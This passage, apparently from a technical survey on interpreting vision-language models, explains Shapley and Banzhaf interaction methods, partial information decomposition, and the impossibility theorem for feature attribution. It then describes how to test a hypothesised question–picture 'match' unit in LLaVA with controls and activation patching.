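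With many patches and words, the interaction between two of them also depends on which others are present:

$$I_{ab}=\sum_{M}w(M)\big[v(M\cup\{a,b\})-v(M\cup\{a\})-v(M\cup\{b\})+v(M)\big]$$

Here $v(M)$ is the output when the model receives only the tokens in $M$, the sum runs over all sets that contain neither $a$ nor $b$, and $w$ gives the weight of each set. *MultiSHAP* (2025) arranges the interactions between image patches and words in a matrix, using only the model's outputs for masked inputs.

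The main obstacle is the number of sets of tokens. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) consider a CLIP model with 196 image tokens and 30 text tokens, which have $2^{226}$ possible masks and 25,425 pairs, 5,880 of them joining a patch and a word. They sample masks and fit the similarity score with a constant, a score for each token and a score for each pair. They use Banzhaf interactions, which weight the masks differently from Shapley interactions and can favour those that leave most of the input visible, because heavily masked pictures are unlike anything in CLIP's training.

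Because CLIP encodes images and text separately, a researcher can encode 100 masked images and 100 masked texts, then compare every image with every text to get 10,000 scores. Baniecki and colleagues report that this makes the calculation 5 to 20 times faster. It would not work for LXMERT or Gemma 3, where each combination of image and text needs its own run through the fused layers. CLIP has no fused vector, and the modality gap keeps its image and text vectors apart, but its similarity score is a kind of match unit.

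*MultiViz* (2022) uses a test that needs less computation, checking for a non-zero mixed second derivative, $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1\partial x_2$. This test can miss sharp interactions. For example, the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ cannot be written as a sum of one function of $x_1$ and another of $x_2$, but its mixed derivative is zero everywhere except where $x_1 = x_2$.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

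Partial information decomposition asks how much the inputs reveal about an output. Mutual information measures this in bits, as the reduction in uncertainty about the output $Y$ once the inputs are known. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) writes the decomposition for vision $X_V$ and language $X_L$ as

$$I(X_V,X_L;Y)=R+U_V+U_L+S$$

$R$ is redundant information, which either input provides. $U_V$ and $U_L$ are unique to one input, and $S$ is synergistic information, which only the two together provide. Mutual information alone does not determine these terms, so they need a further definition. A common definition compares the actual joint distribution with every joint distribution that has the same relation between each single input and the output. Synergy is the information about the output that is lost when the actual distribution is replaced by the least informative of these.

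| Unit | Variance explained by the best sum | Redundant (bits) | Unique (bits) | Synergistic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the dogs | 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Either is a dog | 67% | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Text and image match | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The counting unit has as much synergy as the match unit, although it only computes a sum. Knowing the text narrows down the count, but determining it requires both inputs. High synergy therefore shows that the output depends on both inputs, but not that a component represents a relation between them.

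In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) applied this method to 26 models on four multiple-choice datasets. They ran each question three times, once normally, once with noise in place of the image, and once with noise in place of the text. They then used small neural networks to estimate the four terms from the answer probabilities and the averaged input vectors. The table gives rank correlations across the models.

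| Dataset | Synergy and accuracy | Language-unique information and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general questions) | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| POPE (presence of objects) | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot (relations between objects) | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA (medical images) | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

On MMBench, the estimated synergy was 1.112 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.167 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Xiu and colleagues conclude that some model families rely on fusion and others on language, and that fusion matters most for the first two datasets.

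The format of the questions complicates this reading. The models answer with a letter, and only the text shows which option each letter stands for. An image alone can hardly predict "B", so almost anything the model takes from the image counts as synergy. *How Vision Becomes Language* gives the identity $I(X_V;Y\mid X_L)=U_V+S$. Xiu and colleagues consistently found $U_V$ near zero, so $S$ is approximately the information the image adds about the answer once the text is known. The accuracy lost without the image measures nearly the same thing, so a strong correlation between the two is unsurprising.

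Answer format may also affect what Xiu and colleagues found about training. In LLaVA-1.5, synergy stayed negligible while only the connector between the encoder and the language model was being trained, and rose once the language model was trained on instructions. But the other terms, including language-unique information, were also negligible in the first stage. When a model gives too little probability to the listed options, they replace its answer probabilities with equal ones. A model that had not yet learned to reply with a letter would therefore seem to use no information.

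The method takes a moderate amount of computation for one model and a large amount for a survey. The four datasets contain 11,479 questions, so running each question three times on 26 models takes about 900,000 runs, for which the researchers used servers with eight A100 graphics processors. The method produces four numbers per model and dataset, which do not show which words and regions interact. Shapley interactions can show this for one input at a time.

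### What the impossibility theorem rules out

People often use attributions to predict how a model would respond if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on this use for methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the input $x$ and the average output for some baseline inputs $b$:

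$$\sum_j\Phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_b[f(b)]$$

A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

The theorem takes one feature and two possible behaviours of the model near $x$, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output stays flat". It has two conditions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around $x$, with some baseline values outside the neighbourhood in question. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine either behaviour near $x$ with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks satisfy. Then any rule that chooses between the two behaviours from the attribution alone obeys

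$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

These are the worst-case chances of recognising the first and the second behaviour. A coin toss already reaches 0.5 + 0.5.

Suppose two models each take a single feature, the brightness of a picture, and both output 1 at the picture's actual brightness and 0 at a black baseline. Completeness then requires that brightness get an attribution of 1 in both models. But one model's output may be flat around the actual brightness while the other's rises steeply, so the attribution doesn't show how the output responds to small changes in brightness.

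| Method | Covered by the theorem? |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients; SHAP in its usual form | Yes, both are complete and linear |
| Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME | No |
| Attention weights, rollout, the 2021 and 2026 relevance rules, DAAM | No, their scores do not add up to a difference from a baseline |
| Weighted Banzhaf scores | No, they are not complete in general |
| Ablation, activation patching, steering | No, they query the model directly |

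SHAP is a widely used method for computing Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and LIME fits a simple linear model around the input. The theorem concerns scores for individual features, so it does not directly cover a matrix of pairwise interactions.

Methods that the theorem does not cover can also be unreliable. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed near chance on almost all of eight datasets, but gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did no better on the three image datasets. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for all models in the class. Individual SHAP maps may still be correct, and knowledge about a particular model could make its attributions informative.

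*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, which applies even to very simple functions, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones. This suits the match unit, where the word and the dog should be scored as a pair rather than separately.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a more direct remedy, which is to define the question precisely and query the model many times. For one feature and a model whose output changes at a limited rate $L$, they test whether the output ever moves by at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ random queries, the test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability of at least

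$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

If the fraction is 0.1, 22 queries give a 90% chance of success. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, reaching about 20,000 for ten features in the example. A label helps by narrowing down which inputs to try.

### Testing a "match" unit

Researchers can test the predictions of a relational label as they would those of any other label. Suppose a researcher suspects that a direction at the last word of a question to LLaVA means "the animal in the question is the animal in the picture". The researcher finds the direction using ten animals and keeps ten others for the test. The test pairs the question "Is there a ... in the picture?" for each new animal with each of 100 new photographs, ten per animal. The animal in the question matches the one in the picture in 100 of the 1,000 runs.

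A perfect match unit would be active in those 100 runs and silent in the other 900. Its average would be 0.1 for every word and every photograph, so the additive projection would again explain none of its variation. A unit that fired on an arbitrary one-to-one pairing of animals would give the same result, so identifying a match unit also requires checking that its activity falls on the matching pairs.

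The unit might also respond to the answer being "yes" rather than to a match. Asking "Is the dog missing from the picture?" separates the two possibilities. With a photograph of a dog, the right answer is "no", but a unit that responds to a match should stay active.

For the intervention, the researcher records the unit's activation while LLaVA answers a question about a horse with a horse in the picture. The researcher then shows the model a photograph of a dog, asks whether there is a cat in it, and copies in only that unit's activation. If the unit represents a match between question and picture, the answer should change from "no" to "yes", without any mention of a horse. If the question is instead whether the cat is missing, the same copy should change "yes" to "no", which a unit for "yes" could not do. Copying the activation from another mismatched run, such as a question about a horse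 with a picture of a sheep, should leave both answers unchanged. If the copy works only when the two runs involve the same animal, the unit probably represents the animal's identity rather than the match.

The search may also fail because no single direction stores the relation. Attention compares queries with keys, so a model could compute the match in its attention weights and pass on only the result for that animal. Gemma's attribution graphs would not show this computation because they freeze the attention. The researcher could instead copy the attention weights of individual heads from a matching run into a mismatched one, using the same questions and controls.
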